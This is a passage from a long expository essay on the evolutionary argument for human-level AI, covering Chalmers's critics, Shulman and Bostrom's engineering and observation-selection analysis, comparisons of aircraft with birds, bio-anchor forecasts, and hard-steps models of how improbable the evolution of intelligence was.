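Luck is better treated as a separate premise, as in Shulman and Bostrom's non-hardness premise. They also restated Chalmers's argument with his qualifier in square brackets and added "probably" to premise 2 and the conclusion. Adding "probably" is sensible because one success by a different method is evidence of what engineers can do, but it doesn't prove it.

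### Complexity in the 2012 symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two special issues to replies. Guest editor Awret (2012) writes in *Introduction* that the plan came out of a party at a consciousness conference in Tucson. The issues contained 26 contributions. Chalmers considered seven of them wholeheartedly skeptical of the intelligence explosion, and thought that only three of those seven addressed his arguments in detail.

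One of these three came from Arkady Plotnitsky, a philosopher and cultural theorist, and concerned complexity. Awret reports Plotnitsky's view that nobody can simulate microphysical processes as closely as they like, and that neither emulation nor evolution gives good reason to expect AI soon. Emulation may be out of reach for a very long time if the brain is complex enough, and so may artificial evolution if evolution needed enough complexity.

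Chalmers answered questions about emulation with a timetable. He thought that by 2100 people would very probably be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and how those connections change. He allowed another century for the remaining structure inside nerve cells and the brain's overall architecture, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". An emulation also doesn't have to track every particle, because a simulated brain could diverge from what the original would have done and still work as a brain.

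Chalmers found the evolutionary case trickier. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than the brain they produced. But artificial evolution does not have to reproduce that history. It only has to produce an intelligent system, and could do so by a quite different route. A critic therefore has to show that intelligence depends on a kind of complexity that people cannot supply within centuries. Showing that the history was complicated is not enough, because most of its detail, such as which beetle ate which leaf, presumably had no bearing on intelligence.

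Chalmers had no decisive argument against this, but he said he would be surprised if it were true. He added that artificial evolution already had "some strong accomplishments" after a few decades, without naming any. This is weak support, because a program that evolves a good solution to a small problem shows that selection works on computers, which few critics doubt. Plotnitsky questions whether artificial evolution could also produce a mind. But his objection is also incomplete, since a complicated history doesn't show that a simpler one would have failed.

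### Understanding, bodies and culture

Three other skeptics thought that Chalmers had left out something essential to human intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed understanding. In Awret's summary, she argued that the brain is not computational and that consciousness is crucial for values, understanding and wisdom. Chalmers replied that his arguments do not equate intelligence with information processing, and that readers could substitute "understanding" for "intelligence" throughout. Evolution produced creatures that understand, he argued, so there is reason to think that people can produce machines that understand.

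The substitution keeps the form of the argument but exposes it to the objections from Searle and Block. Chalmers had set those aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour, and understanding in Greenfield's sense is more than behaviour. His fallback was the view that a system with the same internal computational structure as a person would also share the person's inner life. That view helps the case for an emulated brain, which copies the structure, but not for an artificially evolved mind, which might have a completely different one. A defender could answer that natural selection never rewarded understanding directly either. It favoured animals for what they did, and understanding came along with the behaviour. Whether the same would happen in a computer is an open question, so Greenfield's objection weakens the evolutionary argument more than the emulation argument.

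The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) that intelligence depends on a rich exchange with the world through the senses and muscles, and could not arise in a closed system. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge only from a network of people and computers, which he called the "Global Brain". Awret adds that Heylighen doubted whether anyone could simulate senses that evolution had honed over hundreds of millions of years.

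Chalmers answered that if intelligence needs a body, engineers can provide one. They could put the AI in a robot with cameras, which can use the real world, or simulate a body and its surroundings along with the brain, which would take more computing power. This is a good answer to the question of whether human-level AI is possible. Embodiment is harder to provide for artificial evolution, though, because the search has to test every candidate in some environment, whereas a brain emulation needs only one body and one environment. Using real robots would avoid the simulation, but their trials can't run faster than real time. Heylighen's point is therefore more a reason to expect artificial evolution to need a lot of computing power or time than a reason to reject the argument.

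The psychiatrist Chris Nunn held that information always depends on context, which makes intelligence hard to define. Chalmers took Nunn's main concern to be culture and gave the same kind of answer, proposing to surround the AI with other intelligent systems. Turing's earlier proposal to educate his child machine was similar. Nunn's concern also bears on premise 1. If adults owe much of their intelligence to what earlier generations taught them, natural selection produced only the capacity to learn that part. Engineers would then have less to match, as long as they had a culture to teach from.

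The AI researcher Igor Aleksander claimed that nobody could design a machine more intelligent than a human without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replied that artificial evolution and machine learning could take a route quite different from that of human intelligence, so their designers would not need such knowledge. This exchange helps the evolutionary argument, because natural selection produced humans without relying on any knowledge of psychology.

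### The demotion

Chalmers concluded that the evolutionary argument was still worth taking seriously, but that the worries about complexity and observers raised enough doubt that it was "probably best to give it a secondary role" and rely mainly on the emulation argument. He did not think this weakened his larger case, which needed only one sound argument for human-level AI.

The worry about observers justifies ranking emulation higher, since the case for copying a brain does not depend on how likely brains were to evolve. Complexity is a weaker reason. Evolution's history is more complicated than a brain, as Chalmers said, but an emulation has to duplicate the brain at least roughly, and he had just explained that nobody needs to duplicate the history.

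The ranking also depends on the time frame. Chalmers's cautious timetable for emulation runs to about 2300, which is soon enough to support a claim that AI will arrive within centuries, but too late to support his estimate of better than even odds before 2100. Unless he privately expected emulation much sooner, most of that probability has to come from other routes to AI.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the brain is not mechanical, in which case every route fails. If the brain is mechanical, suppose emulation has an 80% chance of succeeding within three centuries and, if emulation fails, engineers have a 50% chance of finding some other design. The total chance of human-level AI is then 85.5%. If evidence that evolution was lucky cut the engineers' chance from 50% to 20%, the total would fall by less than six points, to 79.8%.

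If the deadline is 2100 and emulation has only a 10% chance of meeting it, the total is about 52% with the other figures unchanged, and the same evidence of luck would cut it to about 27%. Chalmers could reasonably rank the evolutionary argument second when he was defending a claim about centuries. But what evolution's success shows about the difficulty of the problem matters far more to his forecast about this century than that ranking implies.

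## 2012: From what evolution found to what engineers can build

Most of Chalmers's critics asked whether evolution had some advantage that engineers lack. In the same journal in 2012, Shulman and Bostrom asked how good engineers would have to be for evolution's success to be evidence that they could succeed too. Because the argument leaves the method open, they wrote one version for engineers using any method and another for engineers using evolution's method.

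### Two versions, step by step

The problem-difficulty version has four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it is not hard for evolutionary processes (the non-hardness premise).
3. If it is not hard for evolutionary processes, then building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers (the engineering premise).
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.
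5. Therefore engineers will build human-level AI before long.

The evolutionary-algorithm version keeps premises 1 and 2 and continues differently:

3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to match, on a human timescale, the relevant selection in our evolutionary past (the compute premise).
4. Therefore people will before long be able to evolve systems with human-level intelligence on computers.

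Only the problem-difficulty version predicts what engineers will do, so it needs premise 4. Shulman and Bostrom were willing to grant that premise, but it is compatible with a long delay. Leonardo da Vinci designed flying machines about four centuries before the Wright brothers flew. Birds had shown him that flight was possible, and flight turned out not to be extremely difficult, but he could not have worked out the date from either fact.

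Because the versions share only their first two premises, many objections threaten one and leave the other largely intact.

| Objection | Threatens the problem-difficulty version? | Threatens the evolutionary-algorithm version? |
|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence took extraordinary luck | Yes | Yes |
| Engineers lack a crucial idea | Yes | Not much, since the search might find it |
| Engineers have failed to match other products of evolution | Yes | Not directly |
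| Matching evolution's search takes too much computation | No | Yes |
| Random changes usually break computer programs | Not much, since programmers can repair them | Yes |

Switching versions of the argument can help someone who doubts only the compute premise, but not someone who doubts the non-hardness premise. Shulman and Bostrom switched to the problem-difficulty version because they could not find an estimate that supported the compute premise, and they thought its premises "might be easier to support on intuitive grounds". The argument then depends mostly on the engineering premise.

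### From "not hard" to "not extremely difficult"

Shulman and Bostrom described a world of non-hard intelligence, in which many simple algorithms for intelligence exist, a smooth path of small improvements leads to them, and most planets with life develop human-level minds. If that is our world, the smooth path also helps engineers, because they can tell when they are making progress. But a search that reliably succeeds when evolution runs it across a whole planet can still be infeasible in a laboratory.

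Suppose that one blind try in 10^25 produces an intelligent design, and that evolution makes 10^30 tries on each living planet. Practically every such planet will produce intelligence, so the problem is not hard for evolution. A laboratory that can make only 10^12 blind tries has about one chance in ten trillion of success. Its engineers can expect to succeed only if their understanding replaces at least thirteen orders of magnitude of trial and error. The engineering premise is that understanding can make up the shortfall, whatever the real numbers are.

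Short statements of the argument often assume this premise by using the word "should". The AI Alignment Forum's entry *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* states that intelligent humans with a plan "should produce it much faster". A survey of forecasting research, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes a common argument in which purposeful engineering "should achieve similar results more efficiently". Both summarize the belief fairly but give no reason for it.

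### The danger of circularity

One possible reason is optimism about human problem-solving in general or the ingenuity of AI researchers in particular. Shulman and Bostrom warned that such optimism needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument. Otherwise the argument assumes its own conclusion, that engineers are good enough to build a mind. They added that someone confident enough in engineers doesn't need the argument at all, because if AI researchers can be expected to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind search, it hardly matters whether intelligence is one of them.

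A small model shows that the argument can avoid being either unsupported or superfluous, although it seems that it must be one or the other. In the model, a problem's difficulty is the number of blind tries it requires, in orders of magnitude. Suppose that a person who ignores evolution thinks every difficulty from 0 to 100 equally likely, that evolution succeeded without unusual luck, and that its success shows the difficulty of intelligence to be at most 40. The engineers' reach is the hardest problem on this scale that they can solve by any method.

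| Engineers' reach | Chance of success, ignoring evolution | Chance of success, given evolution | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| 20 | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| 40 | 40% | 100% | 60 points |
| 70 | 70% | 100% | 30 points |
| 95 | 95% | 100% | 5 points |

The numbers are invented, but other starting opinions give the same general pattern. Evolution's success raises confidence that engineers will succeed most when they are about as capable as evolution was. It adds little if they are far weaker, because the problem may still be beyond them, or far stronger, because they would probably have succeeded anyway. The argument is superfluous only towards the bottom of the table, and it is circular only if someone uses evolution's success to decide which row engineers belong in.

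The problems that are hard for blind search are often not the ones that are hard for engineers, though the model assumes they are the same. Engineers built machines that multiply large numbers long before they built any that could walk over rough ground, whereas evolution produced superb walkers but nothing that easily multiplies large numbers. If intelligence is more like walking than like multiplication, engineers are less capable of building it than their general record suggests.

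So a defender of the argument needs a record of how well engineers have done on problems that evolution has already solved. Shulman and Bostrom ended their paper with a list of useful research, including how easily other programming techniques can reproduce what evolved designs do in various domains.

### Evolution with a programmer

Bostrom returned to the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that blind evolution has produced human-level intelligence at least once, so an evolutionary process that an intelligent programmer designs and guides should be able to do so far more efficiently. This version falls between the two from 2012, since it still relies on evolution but the programmer applies foresight in choosing the fitness function, the tests and the kinds of variation.

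A programmer could in principle copy natural selection and remove its obvious waste, and the result would need less computation than the original. Even if the reduction were large, the search could still need more computation than anyone can obtain. To guide the search, the programmer must also know what to reward. Fogel, Owens and Walsh, for example, had to correct their first scoring rule for prime numbers. That kind of mistake is much harder to spot in a test of general intelligence than in a machine with a few states.

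Bostrom did not think the restatement justified much confidence. Moravec had written that evolved intelligence "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order", and Bostrom rejected both parts of this claim. He argued that evolution at best sets an upper limit on how difficult intelligence is to design, and that this limit could be far above what engineers can do now. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online guide to the chapter, summarizes his view as being that evolution shows human-level intelligence is possible, but that it is unclear how much this reveals about the effort required.

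He supported this caution with examples. Engineers had matched evolution at flight, sonar, magnetic navigation, chemical weapons, light detection and many kinds of mechanical performance. But they had failed to match it at self-repair, immune defence and morphogenesis, the process by which a body grows into its shape.

### When engines caught up with birds

Moravec used flight as an example, and later researchers have quantified it. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that the date of the first aeroplane depended mainly on engine power per unit of weight. He formed this idea before looking at data, then found that the Wright brothers' engine had a power-to-weight ratio close to that of bird muscle. An assistant collected figures for other engines of the period. Their ratio rose over the years and reached that of bird muscle at about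 the time powered flight arrived. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

The assistant could not find the power or weight of many early engines, and most of the steam figures include the weight of an entire locomotive, which makes steam look worse than it was. Kokotajlo chose his measure knowing when the Wrights had flown, so the match is an easier test than a real prediction.

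His explanation raises another difficulty. He argued that a powerful enough engine makes flight possible even with a crude design, but that Leonardo's machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times stronger. The date of flight therefore depended on the designers' skill as well as the engines available, and better designers could have flown with weaker engines. One success at one combination of power and skill cannot show that parity with muscle was the threshold.

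Kokotajlo makes a better case against people who infer from the brain's complexity that AI must be far away. Evolution tends to produce intricate, efficient designs even where simple, wasteful ones would work. An animal with a brain ten times as large would need far more energy and would have trouble being born, so selection favours intricate designs that save energy and space. Engineers can buy more hardware instead. To show that AI is distant, a critic has to name a property of the brain that AI needs and that engineers will not soon supply. He suggested that a critic of flight in 1895 could have named energy efficiency and control in the air as such properties of birds. Aircraft turned out not to need a bird's efficiency, and engineers found ways to control them.

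He called the case of flight weak evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, and wanted to know whether the case was typical. He thought that if it were, it would be strong evidence that such AI is near.

### The measure decides the winner

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with nine flying machines. One measure of efficiency was the flier's mass times the distance it travels, divided by the energy it uses. The best animal was the wandering albatross, at 1.4 to 3.0 kilogram-metres per joule, and the best machine was the Boeing 747-400, at 0.39 to 0.83. The albatross was therefore roughly two to eight times as efficient on this measure.

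Leaving out mass changes the result enormously. On distance per unit of energy alone, the monarch butterfly beat the best machine, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel, by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000. By the central estimates, the Boeing is about three times as efficient as the butterfly when mass is counted, but about 170 million times less efficient when it isn't. The measure that includes mass is more useful to an airline, which needs aircraft that can carry heavy loads.

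AI Impacts informally chose fliers that seemed likely to be efficient, and left out very small drones because it found no data on them. None of the animals or machines had been optimised purely for either measure. AI Impacts regarded the results as weak evidence about the best that engineers or evolution could achieve.

In a narrower comparison, *Aerodynamic efficiency of gliding birds vs comparable UAVs* (Harvey and Inman, 2021) looked at the lift-to-drag ratios of birds in steady glides and drones of similar size. This ratio determines how far a glider travels for each metre it descends. Harvey and Inman had expected a difference but found no definitive evidence that any gliding species was more or less efficient than a comparable drone. Estimates for birds vary with the method of measurement, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

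Birds still do things that aircraft designers find difficult. Schreiber (2024), in *Robot flies like a bird*, describes a robot with real pigeon feathers that researchers built to learn how birds stay stable without a vertical tailfin. Removing the fin could save aircraft a lot of energy, but the industry has struggled to do it. A critic who is free to choose the measure can always find one on which aircraft fail. The satirical essay *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* exaggerates this kind of comparison, marking aircraft down for flapping too slowly and for being less steady than a hummingbird in violent turbulence.

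The Wright Flyer is the most useful machine in the AI Impacts data for the engineering premise. It flew, although by the central estimates it was about fifty times less efficient than an albatross, even after accounting for mass. A machine can therefore succeed at a task while being far less efficient than an animal that does it.

### Putting a price on human design

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, also used efficiency comparisons in an influential forecast. She estimated when people would be able to afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from the computation that a human brain performs and had to decide whether an artificial system of equal ability would need more or less.

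Arguments from principle supported both engineers and evolution, since designers have foresight but much of biology is still beyond them. Cotra therefore compared evolved devices with engineered ones. Some comparisons favour nature, such as kidneys with dialysis machines, and others favour engineers, such as leaves with solar panels. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the chart of these comparisons came from Danny Hernandez, who drew on research by Paul Christiano.

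*Biological Anchors* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a further check, in which Cotra compared AI systems with animals that seem to have similar computing capacity. For example, she judged a program that plays the video game StarCraft to be about as impressive as a honeybee. The essay reasonably asks what the two are supposed to be impressive at. Cotra settled on a tenfold penalty, meaning that an AI would need ten times the brain's computation to do the same work. The adjustments in different parts of her forecast ranged from about tenfold to a thousandfold. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, similarly describes human devices as generally not very efficient compared with nature's.

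These penalties estimate how much a human-level machine will cost to run or train if engineers can design one. They cannot show that engineers will find the design, because every pair in the comparison contains a working device, which excludes the problems engineers have failed to solve. Using the modest penalty to support the engineering premise would therefore be circular.

The speed at which engineers improve their designs is better evidence of what they can build. Astral Codex Ten's later essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that better algorithms had recently made AI training about three times as efficient each year, whereas Cotra had assumed a yearly gain of roughly 30%. If that pace continued, it would cancel a tenfold penalty in about two years and a thousandfold one in a little over six. This is the outside evidence that Shulman and Bostrom asked for, because it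 comes from AI research rather than from evolution. Their other warning also applies, because the evolutionary argument adds less as such evidence gets stronger.

### Where engineers still lag

Bostrom's three examples of where engineers fall short of evolution have held up fairly well. A modern camera can zoom further than a human eye and record finer detail, but its scratched lens does not heal, and it does not grow itself from nutrients. The talk *Biorobotics engineering with agential materials* describes a living body as solving problems at many levels, from networks of molecules through tissues to the whole organism, and concludes that engineered constructs are "still very far behind".

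Biologists have made some progress on morphogenesis. Scientific American's *Synthetic Morphology Lets Scientists Create New Life-Forms* describes an emerging field in which researchers study how far they can alter the natural shapes of living matter. But they work with living material, which already contains most of evolution's solution. They have shown that people can redirect growth, which is much easier than designing something that grows.

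Engineers have not yet built a machine that can self-replicate like a bacterium, which gathers raw materials from its surroundings and makes a complete working copy of itself. But any computer can copy a program in moments, and a technician can replace a broken processor, so the program does not have to repair it. A human-level AI would need to think as well as a person, but not to grow, fight infection or reproduce. The failures on Bostrom's list therefore count less against the engineering premise than one would expect from their number.

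Engineers have done best where they wanted a single performance, such as speed or range, and could ignore everything else an animal's body has to do. Aircraft surpassed birds at carrying heavy loads quickly over long distances, but nobody had to build one that could also hover at a flower, land on a twig and catch a fly. Engineers have done worst at systems in which many functions have to work together without supervision. Shulman and Bostrom's definition of human-level AI covers virtually all cognitive domains, so meeting it requires breadth.

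### Is there a base rate?

Bostrom named five abilities that engineers have matched and three that they have not, a success rate of 63%. That figure can't serve as a base rate, because he picked the cases to illustrate a point. It also depends on how the abilities are divided. Counting hovering, perching and soaring separately would add failures, while counting speed, altitude and payload separately would add successes.

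Other biases have known directions. Engineers seldom try to copy abilities that nobody would pay for, so some apparent failures only show a lack of interest. Comparisons of efficiency overrate engineers by leaving out the problems they haven't solved. They can also underrate engineers, because designers may have sacrificed the qualities being compared for speed or low cost. The record also shifts in engineers' favour over time, because they may yet solve problems they have failed at and almost never lose a solution once they have it. This is a reason to expect engineers to match a given ability eventually, but it gives little indication of how long they will take.

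A fairer test would begin with a list of evolved abilities, compiled by someone who did not know how engineers had fared with them. For each ability, researchers would record when serious work began, whether partial success was measurable, and how many years passed before a machine matched the animal. Without such a list, the cases support only a rough judgement that engineers have often matched a specific ability once they could measure progress towards it and had suitable materials or power, usually with a design unlike nature's. On that judgement, engineers' reach is neither negligible nor unlimited. In the model, evolution's success is informative within that range, provided that it was not a fluke.

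## 2012 to 2026: Was the evolution of human intelligence luck?

Both versions of the evolutionary argument need the non-hardness premise. Shulman and Bostrom explained why the fact that human intelligence evolved is much weaker evidence for this premise than it seems. They compared the hypothesis that human-level minds evolve on most planets with life with the hypothesis that workable designs are so rare that evolution finds one on only one such planet in 10^1000. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced it, because there is nobody on the other planets to observe the failure. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observations can be made only where there are observers.

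In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, the slides for a talk, Shulman argued that finding sonar on Earth is evidence about how hard it is to evolve, but finding intelligence here is not. People could have lived on a planet without bats or dolphins. If one theory implies that 1% of planets with people have sonar and another implies 90%, finding sonar on Earth favours the second theory by 90 to 1. But all planets with people have intelligence, whichever theory is true, so finding it here favours none of them. An engineer therefore can't infer that sonar and intelligence were about equally hard to evolve from the fact that both evolved on Earth.

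### Does our existence count as evidence?

The physicist Brandon Carter made this point in 1983 using Bayes' rule. Under that rule, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than the other. Carter argued that people trying to explain life on Earth were certain to find it there, whether life starts easily or almost never. Finding it therefore has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses and does not change the odds between them.

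Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, objects that Carter treats old evidence as worthless merely because it is already known. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises the objection as saying that we should use the probabilities that held before life began, when Earth was just another lifeless planet of its type. Life's later appearance here would then be good evidence that life starts easily.

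That would be right if somebody had picked out Earth in advance. If a friend names a lottery ticket before the draw and it wins, you have reason to suspect the draw was rigged, but reading about the winner in a newspaper gives you no such reason, because somebody was going to win. We picked out Earth only because we live on it. Whitmire's method is therefore justified only if a person's own existence counts as something that might easily not have happened, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

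### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom introduced the disagreement with an example. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. The people know how the experiment works but not how the coin landed. You are one of them, and you learn that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

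The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of the actual observers in your reference class, the group you compare yourself with. Suppose that the class includes everyone God creates. Then the first ten rooms contain 100% of the class if the coin landed heads and 1% if it landed tails. Being in one of those rooms therefore favours heads by 100 to 1, so the probability of heads is 100/101, or about 99%.

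The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the rule that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Under SIA, before you know your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads because it gives 100 times as many people in your position. Finding that you are in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by 100 to 1, as before. The two effects cancel, so the probability of heads is one half.

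| Rule | Probability of heads before you know your room | Probability of heads once you know it is among the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, everyone in the reference class | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

SSA's answer depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, everyone in it has the same evidence whichever way the coin fell, and SSA also gives one half. The choice of class makes no significant difference to SIA's answer.

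### Hard and easy evolution under each rule

The two hypotheses about evolution can take the place of the coin. If you start out equally confident in each, then under SSA, with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, you should remain so, because on either hypothesis every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. SSA is thus a precise form of the selection-effect objection.

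Under SIA, the easy hypothesis gives 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so it becomes 10^1000 times as likely as the hard one. Ordinary evidence could hardly reverse this. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, even if biology favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

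SIA does not imply that intelligence evolves everywhere. If intelligence evolved quickly on most planets, few civilisations would be in our position, on a planet 4.5 billion years old with no sign of other civilisations nearby. Computer simulations could also be conscious, in which case a few advanced civilisations might contain most observers. For these reasons, Shulman and Bostrom concluded that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not astronomically rare.

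Critics think that SIA proves too much. If you give any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain that you live in one, without any astronomical evidence. A reader in LessWrong's discussion of the paper blamed careless use of infinity rather than SIA, but the problem also arises with finite numbers. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an absurd theory that every planet has an unimaginably large number of copies on "other planes". SIA multiplies the theory's probability by the number of copies, so a large enough number can make the theory likely however small its initial probability.

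SSA has strange results too. The reasoning that favours heads in the coin toss also implies that finding yourself early in human history is evidence that few people will come after you. Philosophers have not settled on either rule. If SIA is correct, the non-hardness premise is almost certainly true, and someone who knew nothing about fossils could reach that conclusion, so evidence from Earth's history matters mainly to those who reject SIA.

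Even without SIA, the most extreme odds are plausible only if the universe is very large. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) models N habitable planets, each with a limited time in which life can start. If each planet has a chance p of producing observers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The observable universe has roughly 10^24 stars. With one habitable planet per star and odds of one in 10^1000, the chance that observers exist anywhere in it is about 10^−976. Since observers do exist, either the odds are better than that or the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see, as some cosmological theories imply. With odds of one in 10^20, observers would almost certainly exist somewhere in the observable universe, but human intelligence would still be an extraordinary fluke.

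### Clever animals outside our own line

Our existence required evolution to produce each of our ancestors' essential features once, but not to produce similar features again in animals that are not our ancestors. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait, can therefore be evidence about how hard a trait is to evolve, even under SSA. This is a better reason to take Moravec's examples of clever animals seriously than the one he gave.

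The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. According to Shulman and Bostrom, it was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, and it was also an ancestor of earthworms. Octopuses later evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, along with good memories, visual signals and the use of tools. Our last common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, who had not been trained to do so, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Our last common ancestor with elephants, which use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors, lived about 100 million years ago.

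If a step towards a complex brain happened twice independently, that is strong evidence that it was not extremely unlikely. Suppose the step happens at random, on average once in 10^15 years on a planet like Earth. Our own line must have taken it, however unlikely it was, but the chance that another line also took it within 560 million years is only about one in 1.8 million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that, for evolution in general, a second independent instance rules out extremely long average waits, and they note that multicellular life is thought to have originated more than 40 times.

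This evidence covers only what evolved after the lines split. All these animals inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor, and nerve cells may have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. The ancestor might also have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible much later. Something similar happened with eyes. They evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Planet-wide conditions, such as geology, could also have been lucky, although Shulman and Bostrom thought this kind of luck was unlikely to matter to AI designers.

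Another doubt is whether the designs of octopus and crow brains could be extended to human-level intelligence. Chess programs beat people at chess, but their methods are hard to extend to other mental work. If octopus and crow brains have similar limits, their repeated evolution shows only that limited designs are easy to find.

### How birds and mammals built their brains

Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a series of studies published in *Science* that February as the best evidence yet that birds and mammals did not inherit the circuits behind their intelligence from a common ancestor. Even so, the circuits are surprisingly similar.

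One of the studies was Rueda-Alaña and colleagues' *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025). The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain, which includes the cortex in mammals. *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*, an account from Ikerbasque, the research foundation of one of the scientists, Fernando García-Moreno, says the researchers traced the circuits of birds, mammals and reptiles by studying embryos and the genes active in single cells. Most of the excitatory neurons, which carry information through the pallium, had evolved in new and different ways in each group. A few types had similar genetic profiles in birds and mammals, which suggests they are ancient.

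These results strengthen the case for convergence, because evolution seems to have reached similar circuits by different routes. The ancient cell types may still have come from a lucky ancestor, but that gives luck a smaller role than if birds and mammals had inherited the circuits whole. However, according to *Conscious birds*, a review of bird neuroscience, birds have layers and columns like those of the mammalian cortex only in the sensory areas of the pallium. The similarity is therefore stronger evidence that evolution can easily find good ways to process sights and sounds than that it can easily find good ways to reason.

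### The missing second civilisation

No other animal on Earth has reached the human level. Charles Lineweaver, an astrophysicist at the Australian National University, regards this as strong evidence that evolution does not tend to produce human-like intelligence, a conclusion he stated in the subtitle of *Paleontological Tests* (2007). He returned to the point in an exchange of letters with the economist Robin Hanson in *Inference* (2022). Animals evolved for tens of millions of years on separate continents where we had no ancestors, but none of them developed human technology. Lineweaver compared people with Asian elephants, which also evolved only once and which nobody expects to find on another planet. He thinks that when similar traits do evolve repeatedly, shared ancestry may explain this better than any general pressure to become intelligent.

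The absence of rival species is weaker evidence that human-level intelligence is hard to evolve than it appears. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that people have driven many species to extinction and taken the niche of dominant tool-user. If the first technological species usually prevents others from evolving, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even where intelligence evolves easily. The same applies across continents, since if a South American species had built cities twenty million years ago, it would probably now be the one without equals. The continents do show that human-level intelligence doesn't always evolve within a few million years where there are mammals.

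The comparison with elephants also depends on how narrowly one defines the target. The evolution of *Homo sapiens* in particular was surely improbable, but a human-level AI need not resemble *Homo sapiens*.

*Children of time* (Mussini, 2023) looks for trends towards human abilities in other animals. It uses the encephalisation quotient, which is the weight of an animal's brain divided by the brain weight expected for an animal of its size. *Moeritherium*, one of the earliest known relatives of elephants, had a quotient of about 0.2 some 35 million years ago, and the ancestors of living elephants later reached about ten times that. The common ancestor of whales and hippos had a quotient of about 0.5, and some dolphins now have 4 to 5. Monkeys in the Americas and in the Old World reached high values separately. Nearly all of this growth happened in the last 35 million years or so.

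Mussini concluded that the step from animals to a technological species is probably not what makes such species rare. His evidence mostly concerns lineages other than ours, so the selection effect does not account for it. But relative brain size is a rough measure of intelligence, and most of his examples are mammals, whose brains share the same basic plan. The ability he thinks sets people apart, improving on inherited techniques generation after generation, has evolved only once.

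### What the dates can show

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in roughly another billion years. Carter thought it suspicious that intelligence took about as long to evolve as the planet stays habitable, since evolution and the Sun's brightening have little to do with each other. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we should have appeared earlier. If it typically takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, the rare successes will tend to come late, as ours did. He concluded that intelligence is very unlikely to evolve on any given planet.

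In Carter's model, intelligence requires a series of "hard steps". Each step has a constant chance of happening per year, so low that the average wait is longer than the planet's habitable period. The chance of completing n such steps by time t is proportional to t^n. On planets where all n steps happen within the habitable period T, the chance that they were finished by time t is therefore (t/T)^n, which doesn't depend on how hard the individual steps are.

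Suppose that evolution took 4.5 billion years to produce human intelligence, out of a habitable period of 5.6 billion. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing as early as we did is (4.5/5.6)^7, or 21.6%, close to the figure of about 21% that Shulman and Bostrom quote from Hanson. With 20 hard steps it falls to about 1.3%, and with 100 to about three in ten billion. Evolution therefore cannot have needed luck at hundreds of separate points. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) gives the average finishing time for n hard steps as n/(n + 1) of the habitable period, which for these dates fits about four steps.

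The dates limit the number of hard steps, but not how hard each one was. Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. If we hear only about successful burglars, a lock that takes ten hours on average and one that takes a million years will each seem to have taken about fifteen minutes.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the model in reverse to estimate the expected time for each step. They first assumed that the average wait was equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10^19 years. They then updated this assumption with the dates of four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. In a version that left out sexual reproduction, the dates raised the probability that the chance of success was below one in 10^12 from 49% to 94%.

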